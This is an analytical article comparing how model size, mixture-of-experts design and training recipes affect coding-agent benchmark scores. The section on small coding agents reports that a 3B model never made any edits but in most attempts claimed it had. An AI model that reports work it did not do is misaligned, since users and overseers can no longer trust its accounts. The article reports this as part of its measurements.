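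Sonnet seems to have had more trouble finishing than Opus, even though the spending limit should have hurt Opus more because its tokens cost five times as much. When Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed runs, Sonnet most often failed by filling its context window (35.6%), the amount of text it can process at once, while Opus most often submitted a fix that didn't work (35.9%). The larger model may therefore do better partly because it finds what it needs with less reading.

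SWE-Bench Pro does not provide a usable size comparison for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, because it lists the same 16.2% score for the 120B model in one table and the 20B model in another.

### The number of files

Deng and colleagues found that resolve rates hold fairly steady for fixes within a single file and fall sharply as the number of files grows. They report that the gap between frontier and smaller models "widens dramatically beyond 3 files". For fixes to ten or more files, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still resolve over 10%, while the open models resolve close to 0%.

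This is weaker evidence about size than it appears, because it compares models from different companies. One of the smaller models, Qwen3 32B, was trained differently and resolves only 3.4% of the public tasks overall, so it would score close to zero on any group of hard tasks, whatever made them hard.

The group with ten or more files is also small, at about 20 to 30 tasks, so resolving 10% of them means getting two or three right. If one model resolved three of 25 and another none, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. Changes across many files are probably harder for every model, but we would need evidence from within families to tell whether they are especially hard for the smaller members.

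### Refactoring in SWE Atlas

Some of that evidence comes from *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark from Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro. It covers work other than fixing bugs, with 124 questions about how a codebase behaves, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks (reorganising code without changing what it does). *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports that the refactoring solutions edit 1.7 times as many files as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

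A refactoring must pass the project's tests and satisfy a checklist, which a language model applies. The checklist includes whether the agent made the change everywhere and removed the old code. Every model attempted each task three times. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the Gemini models in mini-SWE-agent, so results in the table can be compared within each family but not between families. All figures are percentages.

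| | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 33.3 | 31.2 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Writing tests | 36.7 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Refactoring | 35.6 | 32.2 | 34.0 | 10.0 |
| Average over all attempts | 34.9 | 31.6 | 23.7 | 15.7 |
| Tasks passed on all three attempts | 22.9 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 7.7 |

Gemini Flash matches Pro at writing tests but scores 24 points lower at refactoring. The refactoring gap is convincing even with 70 tasks, since a gap of about 13 points would be enough if the three attempts at each task counted as one. Pro's 5-point lead on questions about code is within sampling error.

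Flash fails at refactoring mostly because it leaves the work incomplete. If the project's tests were the only requirement, every model in mini-SWE-agent would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks, so Flash would trail Pro by at most 20 points and perhaps by much less. Siegel reports that success at refactoring correlates strongly with whether the agent edited every file that needed changing. A benchmark that only runs tests may therefore miss one of the ways a cheaper tier falls short.

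But the Claude models don't show the same weakness. Sonnet 4.6 trails Opus 4.6 by 3 points at refactoring, which is no wider than its gap at writing tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also released later than Gemini 3 Flash, so newer training may account for part of its lead. A large gap in one of two families isn't enough to conclude that smaller tiers generally struggle with changes across many files.

### Passing every time

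Two models with the same average score can differ in the share of tasks they pass on all three attempts. Suppose each passes a third of its attempts. A model that passes the same third of the tasks every time passes 33% of tasks on all three attempts, while a model with a one-in-three chance of passing any task on each attempt passes only about 4%.

Opus 4.6 is more consistent than Sonnet 4.6. Their average scores differ by 3.3 points, which is within sampling error, but Opus passes about 65 of the 284 tasks on all three attempts and Sonnet passes about 41. This 8.5-point gap exceeds the roughly 6.4 points that sampling error could explain. Tasks passed on all three attempts account for two thirds of Opus's average score and less than half of Sonnet's. Opus is just as consistent in mini-SWE-agent, so Claude Code doesn't seem to be the reason for its consistency.

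Gemini doesn't follow this pattern. For both Pro and Flash, tasks the model passes on every attempt account for slightly under half of its average score. Pro passes more tasks than Flash, but it doesn't pass the tasks it can do any more consistently.

For Claude, a single average therefore understates the benefit of the more expensive tier to users who can't check each result. If they could check results reliably, Sonnet's less predictable successes would be more useful, because a second or third attempt could turn some of its failures into passes.

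### The newest tiers

A new generation can close the gap between tiers within weeks. In R&D World's June 2026 table, Fable 5 scores 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, nearly 11 points above Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. Opus 5 followed in July and scored 79.2%, about the same as Fable 5. Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable than Fable 5 overall, but comparable on many tests and ahead on some.

Scores this high are also hard to interpret, because a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

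The pattern repeated in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the new Opus performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 60% less per token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. In both cases the cheaper model is the newer one, so the results show how quickly training improves, but not what a Fable-sized model with the same training would score.

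Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are a better pair to compare because Anthropic released them six days apart. Sonnet costs half as much per token and scores two points lower on GDPval-AA, a test of work from many occupations. If those are points on an Elo scale, which predicts how often one competitor beats another, Opus would win 50.3% of head-to-head comparisons, which is effectively a tie. However, most of the work in the test isn't programming.

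For software work, Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 for fixing bugs and other well-defined tasks, and Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgement. This is a seller's advice, not a measurement, but it fits the results for o3 and o4-mini, where the cheaper model kept up on mostly small repairs, and for Gemini, where the cheaper model fell behind on refactoring.

OpenAI's launch figures compare models that differ in both tier and generation. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch announcement, early customers compare the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces OpenAI's coding results for the two, and Astra's lead depends on the test. Astra scores 57.7% to Sol's 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only 74.1% to 72.7% on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 coding tasks, where the gap amounts to one or two tasks. Newer training could explain the large lead on Terminal-Bench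 as easily as a larger model could.

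## The Qwen3.5 family: total parameters against active parameters

Alibaba publishes the sizes of its Qwen3.5 models, so we can compare them without guessing their sizes from prices. Alibaba's Qwen team released eight sizes in about two weeks in February and March 2026, and all of them accept images. Five are dense (0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B and 27B) and three are mixture-of-experts models (35B-A3B, 122B-A10B and 397B-A17B).

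The 27B can help show whether total or active parameters matter more, because it has the fewest total parameters and the most active parameters of the four largest models. It should rank last of the four if only total parameters matter, and first if only active parameters do. The other three, which are mixture-of-experts models, are in the same order by either count, so comparing them with each other can't show which count matters more. TeleSWEBench can't show this either, because its only Qwen3.5 models are the 397B and the 35B, both mixture-of-experts.

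In each layer, the 35B-A3B sends a token through 8 of its 256 experts and one more that every token uses, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). The models also differ in depth. The 35B-A3B has 40 layers, the 397B has 60, and the 27B has 64. The 27B therefore puts each token through more successive steps than a model with about 15 times its total parameters, which could help it regardless of its total or active parameter count.

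### Repairs and terminal work

These are the scores, in percent, that Qwen gave for the three smaller models and for the 397B at release:

| | 27B | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B | 397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 27 | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.4 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 49.4 | 52.5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the 397B's 7.2-point lead over the 35B is the only gap that exceeds sampling error if the scores are treated as independent. The 397B leads the 27B by 4.0 points and the 122B by 4.4, but either lead would have to be about 5.4 points to be significant. The 27B solved two more tasks than the 122B. In a task-by-task comparison, the 397B's 20-task lead over the 27B could still be significant if their results differed on fewer than about 100 tasks.

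Terminal-Bench 2 covers a much wider range of work than SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench's 89 handwritten tasks include compiling programs, training models, configuring systems and fixing broken software environments (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Each task has an instruction, an isolated computer system to work in, and tests that check the result. The benchmark's own agent framework, Terminus 2, lets the model type into a terminal session that stays open throughout the task (*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, 2026).

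The 122B leads the 27B by 7.8 points, or about seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks. With so few tasks, two independent scores in this range would have to be about 15 points apart to show a clear difference. Even the 12-point gap between the 397B and the 35B is smaller than that. Alibaba Cloud averages five runs of this benchmark, which reduces the effect of luck in any single run but not the uncertainty from having only 89 tasks.

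### The same models two months later

When Qwen released the next generation, Qwen3.6, in April 2026, it published new results for some Qwen3.5 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the same 27B model scored 75.0%, up from 72.4%. The 35B's score rose from 69.2% to 70.0%, and the 397B's fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. The 397B's lead over the 27B shrank from 4.0 points to 1.2.

The later runs used an internal agent framework with a command line and file-editing tools, and a context window of 200,000 tokens. Qwen's original model cards don't describe the set-up for this benchmark, so it isn't clear what changed. The 27B's gain is 13 tasks, some of which could be ordinary variation between runs.

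A change of set-up can raise one model's score and lower another's. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists scores for versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent. After the upgrade to version 2, GPT-5.2 rose from 71.6% to 76.0% and GPT-5 Mini fell from 62.4% to 56.4%, which widened the gap between them from 9.2 points to 19.6. The best framework also varies by model. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), which used a set of SWE-bench tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got its best results in Codex, while Kimi K2.7 got its best results in OpenCode.

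The April results from Qwen and Alibaba Cloud also include two other repair benchmarks, though not the 122B:

| April 2026 scores (%) | 27B | 35B-A3B | 397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 70.0 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, with some faulty tasks corrected | 51.2 | 44.6 | 50.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.3 | 60.3 | 69.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 52.5 |

On all three repair benchmarks, the 27B is about level with the 397B and ahead of the 35B. Total parameters would predict neither result. The 27B's leads over the 35B on Pro (6.6 points) and Multilingual (9.0 points) exceed sampling error. But on Terminal-Bench, the 27B is level with the 35B and almost 11 points behind the 397B.

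One possible explanation is that the bug report and the code supply most of the information a model needs for a repair task, so the amount of processing per token matters more. Terminal tasks draw on knowledge of many tools and fields, and a model with more total parameters can store more of that knowledge. These scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, shows a similar difference between the two kinds of work. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* reports that the 27B model scores 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro and 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) reports 67.7% and 86.6% for a much larger model in the family, with 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters. The larger model leads by 6 points on repairs and almost 14 on terminal work. Both leads exceed sampling error if the benchmarks are their usual size.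 But the larger model has more total and more active parameters, so the comparison doesn't show which count matters.

Training can matter more than either. Qwen3.6-27B scores 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2, which is 17.7 points above Qwen3.5-27B and 6.8 above the Qwen3.5 397B.

### Using tools and operating screens

Qwen also tested its models on tool use and on operating computers and phones. The scores are percentages, and those for the two smallest models in the table come from Qwen's card for the 4B:

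| Benchmark | Work | 4B | 9B | 27B | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B | 397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 50.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| TAU2-Bench | Customer service | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 86.7 |
| VITA-Bench | Everyday services, such as deliveries | 22.0 | 29.8 | 41.9 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 49.7 |
| DeepPlanning | Making long plans | 17.6 | 18.0 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 24.1 | 34.3 |
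| ScreenSpot Pro | Finding items in screenshots | 60.3 | 65.2 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 35.6 | 41.8 | 56.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| AndroidWorld | Operating phone apps | 58.6 | 57.8 | 64.2 | 71.1 | 66.4 | 66.8 |

The benefit of size depends heavily on the task. On TAU2-Bench, scores barely change between 4B and 122B, though the 2B scores 48.8% and the 0.8B 11.6%. On BFCL-V4, scores improve mostly up to 9B. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 2B*, a copy of Qwen's model card, lists BFCL-V4 scores of 43.6% for the 2B and 25.3% for the 0.8B.

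Desktop computer use keeps improving with model size for longer than answering questions about images does. OSWorld-Verified rises from 35.6% at 4B to 62.2% at 397B, while MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, rises only from 77.6% to 85.0%. A model can apparently be nearly as good as a much larger one at answering questions about an image and still be much worse at using a screen. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, since an OSWorld task takes many steps and an MMMU question takes one answer. But MMMU scores are also closer to the ceiling, so they have less room to rise.

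The 35B's first place on AndroidWorld is probably luck. It leads the 397B by five of the benchmark's 116 tasks, and independent scores would need to differ by about 12 points for the gap to be unlikely to be due to chance. On OSWorld-Verified, which has 369 tasks, that threshold is about 7 points. The 397B's lead of 7.7 points over the 35B just exceeds it, but the smaller gaps among the four largest models do not.

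ScreenSpot Pro is a better candidate for inverse scaling. The 397B scores 4.8 points below the 122B and about the same as the 9B. The benchmark has almost 1,600 questions, so a gap of about 3 points would be enough to suggest a real difference. Saxena and colleagues also found larger models more likely to do worse at some skills, including locating objects. However, Qwen published the 397B's result eight days before the 122B's, so a difference in set-up could explain the gap. The 397B still got the family's best score on OSWorld-Verified.

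### Which count predicts the scores better

Across the seven benchmarks in that table and the two coding benchmarks at release, the 27B never comes first among the four largest models. It comes last on three. This is how it compares with each of the others:

| Compared with | Total parameters, relative to the 27B | Active parameters, relative to the 27B | Benchmarks on which the 27B scores higher |
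|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | 1.3 times | 0.11 times | 6 of 9 |
| 122B-A10B | 4.5 times | 0.37 times | 2 of 9 |
| 397B-A17B | 14.7 times | 0.63 times | 1 of 9 |

Total parameters predict the winner in 18 of these 27 comparisons, and active parameters in 9. Total parameters are the better single predictor, but they fail when two models have similar totals. The 27B usually beats the 35B, which has slightly more total parameters but a ninth as many active parameters.

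A common rule of thumb combines the two counts by taking their geometric mean:

N_eff = √(N_total × N_active)

By this rule, the 35B-A3B is equivalent to a dense model of about 10 billion parameters, the 122B-A10B to one of 35 billion and the 397B-A17B to one of 82 billion. The rule therefore places the dense 27B between the 35B-A3B and the 122B-A10B, which is where it ranks on Terminal-Bench 2, BFCL-V4 and OSWorld-Verified. The rule predicts 21 of the 27 comparisons correctly, only slightly more than total parameters do, and many of the score gaps are within sampling error.

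The smaller dense models are strong evidence against relying on active parameters alone. The 35B-A3B has fewer active parameters than the 4B and the 9B, yet it scores higher than both on all seven benchmarks. On OSWorld-Verified it leads the 9B by 12.7 points, well beyond sampling error. The geometric mean of total and active parameters is almost the same for these two models, so it seems to undervalue total parameters for this kind of work. It overvalues them for repairs, where the 27B matches the 397B. No single formula fits both kinds of work, and the models may also have been trained differently.

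### Gemma 4 and a 35-point gap

Google's Gemma 4 family appears to make a much stronger case for active parameters. Its 31B model is dense, while the 26B-A4B has nearly as many total parameters but only 3.8 billion active ones. Alibaba Cloud tested both alongside the Qwen models in April, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives results on other benchmarks, including for a dense 12B:

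| Benchmark (%) | Tester | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Alibaba | 52.0 | 17.4 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro, corrected | Alibaba | 35.7 | 13.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Alibaba | 42.9 | 34.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Google | 36.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| TAU2-Bench, telecom | Google | 69.3 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, short programs | Google | 80.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 |

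The 34.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is far too large to be chance, but active parameters are unlikely to explain all of it. Qwen3.5's 27B and 35B-A3B differ by about the same ratio in active parameters, yet they are only 5 points apart in the same results. The 26B-A4B also scores twice as high on Terminal-Bench 2 as on SWE-bench Verified, whereas the other four models in Alibaba Cloud's comparison all do better on SWE-bench Verified.

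Alibaba ran the Gemma models in its own internal framework, where a fault in their chat template, the format that marks where each turn in a conversation begins, may have lowered their scores. In a discussion on Google's *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it* page, a user reported that the template left out the marker for the model's turn after a tool call when the model ran in command-line agents such as OpenCode. The model then failed to mark off its reasoning, which leaked into its output. An agent repairing code calls tools dozens of times, so it would encounter this fault repeatedly. Terminus 2 may have avoided the fault because it works through keystrokes in a terminal.

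It isn't known which version of the template Alibaba used. The fault may also have affected models other than the 26B-A4B. After a partial fix in July, a contributor on Hugging Face found that the template still discarded some reasoning around tool calls, and proposed the same correction for the 31B, 12B and 26B-A4B. A shared fault would explain the gap only if it affected the 26B-A4B much more.

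Google's own results suggest that part of the gap is real. The 31B leads the 26B-A4B by 22 points on Terminal-Bench Hard and 26 on the telecom tasks, but by only 3 on LiveCodeBench, where the model writes short programs without acting as an agent. The 12B also scores higher than the 26B-A4B on both agentic tests, though within sampling error, and lower on LiveCodeBench. The 26B-A4B is probably a weaker agent than the 31B, but 17.4% is a poor estimate of its ability.

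Alibaba's own 35B-A3B has a similarly suspicious score of 4.4% on SkillsBench, a set of 78 agent tasks run in OpenCode. The 27B scores 27.2%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the same total and active parameters, scores 28.7%. A model of that size can score much higher than 4.4%, so the Qwen3.5 model's low score must come from its training or from trouble with OpenCode.

### The smallest models that can run a coding agent

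Qwen gives no SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench scores for its 9B and 4B models, but a simpler test gives some idea of how small a model can be and still work as a coding agent. Couch (2026), in *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*, put models in an ordinary coding-agent framework and gave each one ten attempts at a basic refactoring. Finding and changing the code takes a few tool calls.

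| Model | Tested | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | April 2026 | 9 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | September 2026 | 8 |
| Ornith 1.5 9B | September 2026 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.8 4B Distill | September 2026 | 0 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | September 2026 | 0 |
| LFM 2.5 2.6B | September 2026 | 0 |

In December 2025, every model that Couch could comfortably run on a laptop scored zero. The minimum model size for this task therefore fell to about 8 billion parameters in nine months.

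The two Granite models are the only pair from one family, and the difference between them is too large to be chance. The 8B usually completed the task. The 3B read files and updated its plan but never called an editing tool, and in most attempts it still reported that it had made the change. LFM 2.5 kept confusing two file names that were identical except that one had a hyphen where the other had an underscore. Ornith also made many bad edits, but it often kept running tests until it had fixed them, so part of the larger models' advantage was that they could recover from mistakes.

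The 4B's failure is less informative about size. The model was released by another developer, not Qwen, and Couch had to turn off its reasoning, which had used up the 4,096-token output limit on a short riddle. With reasoning off, the model answered every request with a piece of code and never called a tool. Qwen's own 4B scores 79.9% on TAU2-Bench, which requires tool calls, so models of this size can use tools in some settings.

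The Qwen and Gemma models that succeeded nine times out of ten use 3 to 4 billion parameters per token, about as many as the dense models that failed every time. A developer with a slow computer but plenty of memory may therefore do better with a mixture-of-experts model than with a dense model that needs the same amount of computation per token.

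## One training recipe at two sizes: the OpenSWE experiment

Alibaba may not have trained every size of Qwen3.5 in the same way, so a gap between two of the models could come from training as well as size. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed much of this uncertainty by training two sizes of an older Alibaba family, Qwen2.5, with a single recipe. They started from dense base models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants or agents.

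The recipe teaches a model to imitate recorded runs in which a stronger model, GLM-4.7, works through a repair. Fu and colleagues used three sets of runs and two agent frameworks, and tested every combination on SWE-bench Verified. The results show whether the effect of model size changes with the training data.

### The training data

Like those in SWE-bench, each training task has tests that fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. Fu and colleagues built OpenSWE, a system in which language-model agents install each project and write the test script. It produced 45,320 tasks from about 12,800 Python projects. They compared it with SWE-rebench, an earlier collection in which about 18,800 tasks worked on their computers.

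GLM-4.7 attempted every task four times. Fu and colleagues kept its successful runs only from tasks it solved once or twice, which removed the easy tasks and the apparently impossible ones. That left about 13,000 runs from OpenSWE. They don't say how many were left from SWE-rebench, but if the same share was kept, there would be about 5,400. OpenSWE's advantage as training data may therefore come partly from having more runs.

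Both models trained for five passes over the data with the same batch size and learning rates. These settings may suit one model better than the other, since the best learning rate can depend on size. But both models trained on runs recorded in SWE-agent and OpenHands, the frameworks used for testing, so neither should have had much trouble with the command format. Such trouble probably explained much of the small model's lead in TeleSWEBench.

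### The gap between 32B and 72B

These are the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, in percent, averaged over two test runs:

| Training data | Framework | 32B | 72B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | SWE-agent | 50.2 | 63.4 | 13.2 |
| SWE-rebench | OpenHands | 51.4 | 62.4 | 11.0 |
| OpenSWE | SWE-agent | 62.4 | 66.0 | 3.6 |
| OpenSWE | OpenHands | 59.8 | 65.0 | 5.2 |
| Both | SWE-agent | 61.4 | 68.0 | 6.6 |
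| Both | OpenHands | 60.3 | 65.5 | 5.2 |

The 72B model leads in all six comparisons, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the training data. Two independent scores in this range must differ by about 6 points to be distinguishable. Both gaps after training on SWE-rebench are far larger than that, while the gaps after training on OpenSWE are smaller. The 72B model probably still has a real lead of a few points after OpenSWE training, since it is ahead in every comparison.

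The gap narrows because the smaller model gains much more from the switch from SWE-rebench to OpenSWE data. The 32B model gains 12.2 points in SWE-agent and 8.4 in OpenHands, while the 72B model gains 2.6 in each. In SWE-agent, the 32B model trained on OpenSWE data (62.4%) scores about the same as the 72B model trained on SWE-rebench data (63.4%), so switching data helped the 32B model roughly as much as moving to a model with 2.25 times the parameters.

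A change in a gap is less certain than the gap itself because it depends on four scores instead of two. The change would have to be about 8.5 points to exceed sampling error. The gap narrowed by 9.6 points in SWE-agent, which is above that threshold, and by 5.8 points in OpenHands, which is below it. Fu and colleagues also seem to have trained only one model for each combination, and averaging two test runs doesn't reduce the random variation from training.

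The same training put the smaller model ahead on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 much shorter problems that each require a short Python function. The 72B led by 66.8% to 61.4% before training on OpenSWE, but the 32B led by 90.5% to 76.3% afterward, a gap well beyond sampling error. The 72B remained ahead on mathematics, so it hadn't become worse in general. Fu and colleagues don't examine the reversal. One possible reason is that the 72B now answers in a form that the scoring program handles badly.

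### What the results say about larger models

Fu and colleagues conclude that better training data lets models make fuller use of extra parameters. They cite the 72B's lead over the 32B, which is 3.6 points with OpenSWE and 2.4 points (58.5% against 56.1%) in an earlier project, daVinci-Dev. Those leads differ by 1.2 points, or six tasks, and daVinci-Dev used a different training method. In their much more direct comparison with SWE-rebench, the gap is instead smaller with the better data.

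The 72B's advantage over the 32B shrank by more than a ceiling effect alone would predict. A model has less room to improve as its score rises, and one way to allow for this is to compare the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the resolve rate. After training on SWE-rebench in SWE-agent, the odds are 1.73 for the 72B and 1.01 for the 32B, a ratio of 1.7. After training on OpenSWE, the ratio is only 1.2. If it had stayed at 1.7, the 72B would have scored about 74% instead of 66%.

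The teacher, GLM-4.7, may be part of the explanation. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scores 73.8%. Progress probably gets harder as a student that learns by imitation approaches its teacher's level, and the 72B started closer to that level. The 72B may also have needed fewer examples to learn the same habits. Testing these explanations would require a stronger teacher and equal numbers of runs from each collection.

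Fu and colleagues also conclude that the larger model gains more from further training. In SWE-agent, its lead over the smaller model grows from about 3.1 points at early checkpoints to 3.6 after about 484 training steps. In OpenHands, the lead is 5.2 points at both step 199 and step 544. The half-point increase in SWE-agent is two or three tasks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts the variation between runs of one model on this benchmark at about a point, so this increase is not evidence of a trend.

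Both sizes keep improving with more training. Fu and colleagues found that all four learning curves are close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 and no sign of levelling off. The correlations measure how closely the points follow a line, not its slope, so they don't show which size improves faster.

Combining the two collections doesn't clearly favour the larger model either. In SWE-agent, adding SWE-rebench to OpenSWE raises the 72B model's score by 2 points and lowers the 32B model's by 1. Fu and colleagues suggest this may be because smaller models handle mixed data less well. In OpenHands, however, both sizes gain half a point.

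### Other recipes at more than one size

Earlier groups had already trained small and large models on similar data. For example, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects and reports training Qwen2.5-Coder on just 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This raised the model's resolve rate from 1.8% to 10.6% at 7B, from 4.0% to 16.4% at 14B and from 7.0% to 20.6% at 32B.

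Training helped the smaller model more in Lingma SWE-GPT, a system from Alibaba (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2024). It raised a 7B model's score from 5.8% to 18.2% and a 72B model's from 25.4% to 30.2%. The 72B scored 29.0% and 30.2% in two further runs. This is a poor test of size alone, because the 7B started from a model specialised in programming and the 72B from a general one. The 7B narrowed the gap in finding the right files, where its accuracy rose from 19% to 59% while the 72B's rose from 61% to 72%.

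In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at Nvidia have since trained the 7B, 14B and 32B sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on far more data. They first used 300,000 runs in which the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, could read and edit code but not execute it, then about 13,000 runs with execution. The three models scored 46.8%, 54.5% and 57.5% after the first stage, and 52.7%, 60.8% and 62.2% after the second. Most of the benefit of size comes between 7B and 14B. After the second stage, going from 14B to 32B adds only 1.4 points, well within sampling error.

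Another recipe gives some support to the idea that better data helps larger models more. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used the developers' fix to work out which facts an agent has to discover, then guided the teacher towards those facts without showing it the fix. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as teacher, training on these runs instead of ordinary successful ones raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 36.0% to 43.2% and the 32B from 39.6% to 50.4%. The gap between the two sizes doubled from 3.6 to 7.2 points, but on SWE-bench Lite it narrowed slightly, from 6.7 to 6.0.

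The table compares these results on SWE-bench Verified. "Before" means before fine-tuning for SWE-Gym and Lingma, after the first stage for SWE-Hero, and with the ordinary or older data for the rest.

| Training | Sizes | Gap before → after (points) | Odds ratio before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 7B, 32B | 5.2 → 10.0 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Lingma SWE-GPT | 7B, 72B | 19.6 → 12.0 | 5.5 → 1.9 |
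| SWE-Hero | 7B, 32B | 10.7 → 9.5 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Patches to Trajectories | 14B, 32B | 3.6 → 7.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 |
| OpenSWE, in SWE-agent | 32B, 72B | 13.2 → 3.6 | 1.7 → 1.2 |
| OpenSWE, in OpenHands | 32B, 72B | 11.0 → 5.2 | 1.6 → 1.2 |

Better training widens the gap in points in two rows and narrows it in four. Some of this inconsistency comes from measuring in points, because when both models start near zero, as in SWE-Gym, almost any improvement widens the gap. The odds ratio falls in four of the six rows and barely moves in the other two. The increase for *Patches to Trajectories* is within sampling error. So better training reduces the larger model's advantage more often than it increases it, although the recipes differ too much for this to be a general rule.

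The framework can have a similar effect. In MoatlessTools, which takes the model through fixed stages, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without fine-tuning resolved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 3.0% in OpenHands. That 16-point difference is larger than the 12.3-point gain Pan and colleagues got from fine-tuning the same model in OpenHands.

### Gains from training at a fixed size

Three of these recipes, SWE-Gym, SWE-Hero and SWE-Dev, started from the same 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and used OpenHands, so we can use them to compare the benefit of size with progress in training. In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) recorded runs by DeepSeek-V3.

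| Recipe | Published | 7B (%) | 32B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 10.0 |
| SWE-Dev | 2025 | 23.4 | 36.6 | 13.2 |
| SWE-Hero | April 2026 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 9.5 |

Better training added about 42 points at each size in 16 months, while the larger model's lead stayed near 10 points under each recipe. The 7B model of 2026 resolves two and a half times as many tasks as the 32B model of 2024, so comparing only those two could wrongly suggest that size no longer matters.

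SWE-Dev's gap between the 7B and the 32B may slightly overstate the effect of size. Wang and colleagues trained the 32B for eight passes through the data and the 7B for four. The 32B's score also includes 2.6 points from letting the agent take 45 more turns, and it isn't clear whether the 7B got the extra turns too.

"Training" here covers several changes, since the later recipes used more recorded runs, stronger teachers and longer runs. More runs seem to help by themselves. In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same 32B model on increasing numbers of runs. Its score reached 38.0% with 8,209 runs and showed no sign of levelling off.

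The choice of tasks accounts for a smaller part of the gain. Zhao and colleagues recorded DeepSeek-V3.2 on different collections of tasks and trained the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on each set of runs. It scored 54.8% after training on runs from SWE-Gym's tasks and 64.0% after training on runs from Scale-SWE, their own much larger collection. The 9-point difference is substantial, but the score with SWE-Gym's tasks is more surprising, because training on those tasks had brought a 32B model only to 20.6% in 2024. Qwen3-30B-A3B was a better starting point, at 22.0% before training, but it still gained almost 33 points. Much of the progress since 2024 has therefore probably come from better and more numerous demonstrations rather than from better tasks.

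Fu and colleagues put the cost of building OpenSWE's tasks and recording the runs at about $1.47 million. A developer pays that once and can publish the result, as they did with the tasks, but a dense 72B model needs more than twice as much arithmetic as a 32B one for every token it processes.

### A small model trained on one project

Training can also make up for a model's small size by narrowing what the model has to know. The recipes above all train on many projects and aim for a model that can work on any of them. In *SWE-Spot*, Peng, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each of seven Python projects.

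Each copy learned from about 8,000 runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro in that copy's project. In these runs, Gemini explained how parts of the code were designed, filled in missing functions, fixed bugs from the project's history and wrote tests to catch those bugs. To keep the answers out of the training data, Peng and colleagues trained only on material from before 2021 and tested only on later tasks. They tested every model in mini-SWE-agent and averaged three runs. All figures are percentages.

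| Model | Fixing issues (231 tasks) | Writing tests (211) | Adding features (152) | All 594 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Spot, 4B | 19.3 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 17.1 |
| CWM, 32B | 22.2 | 17.4 | 4.2 | 15.9 |
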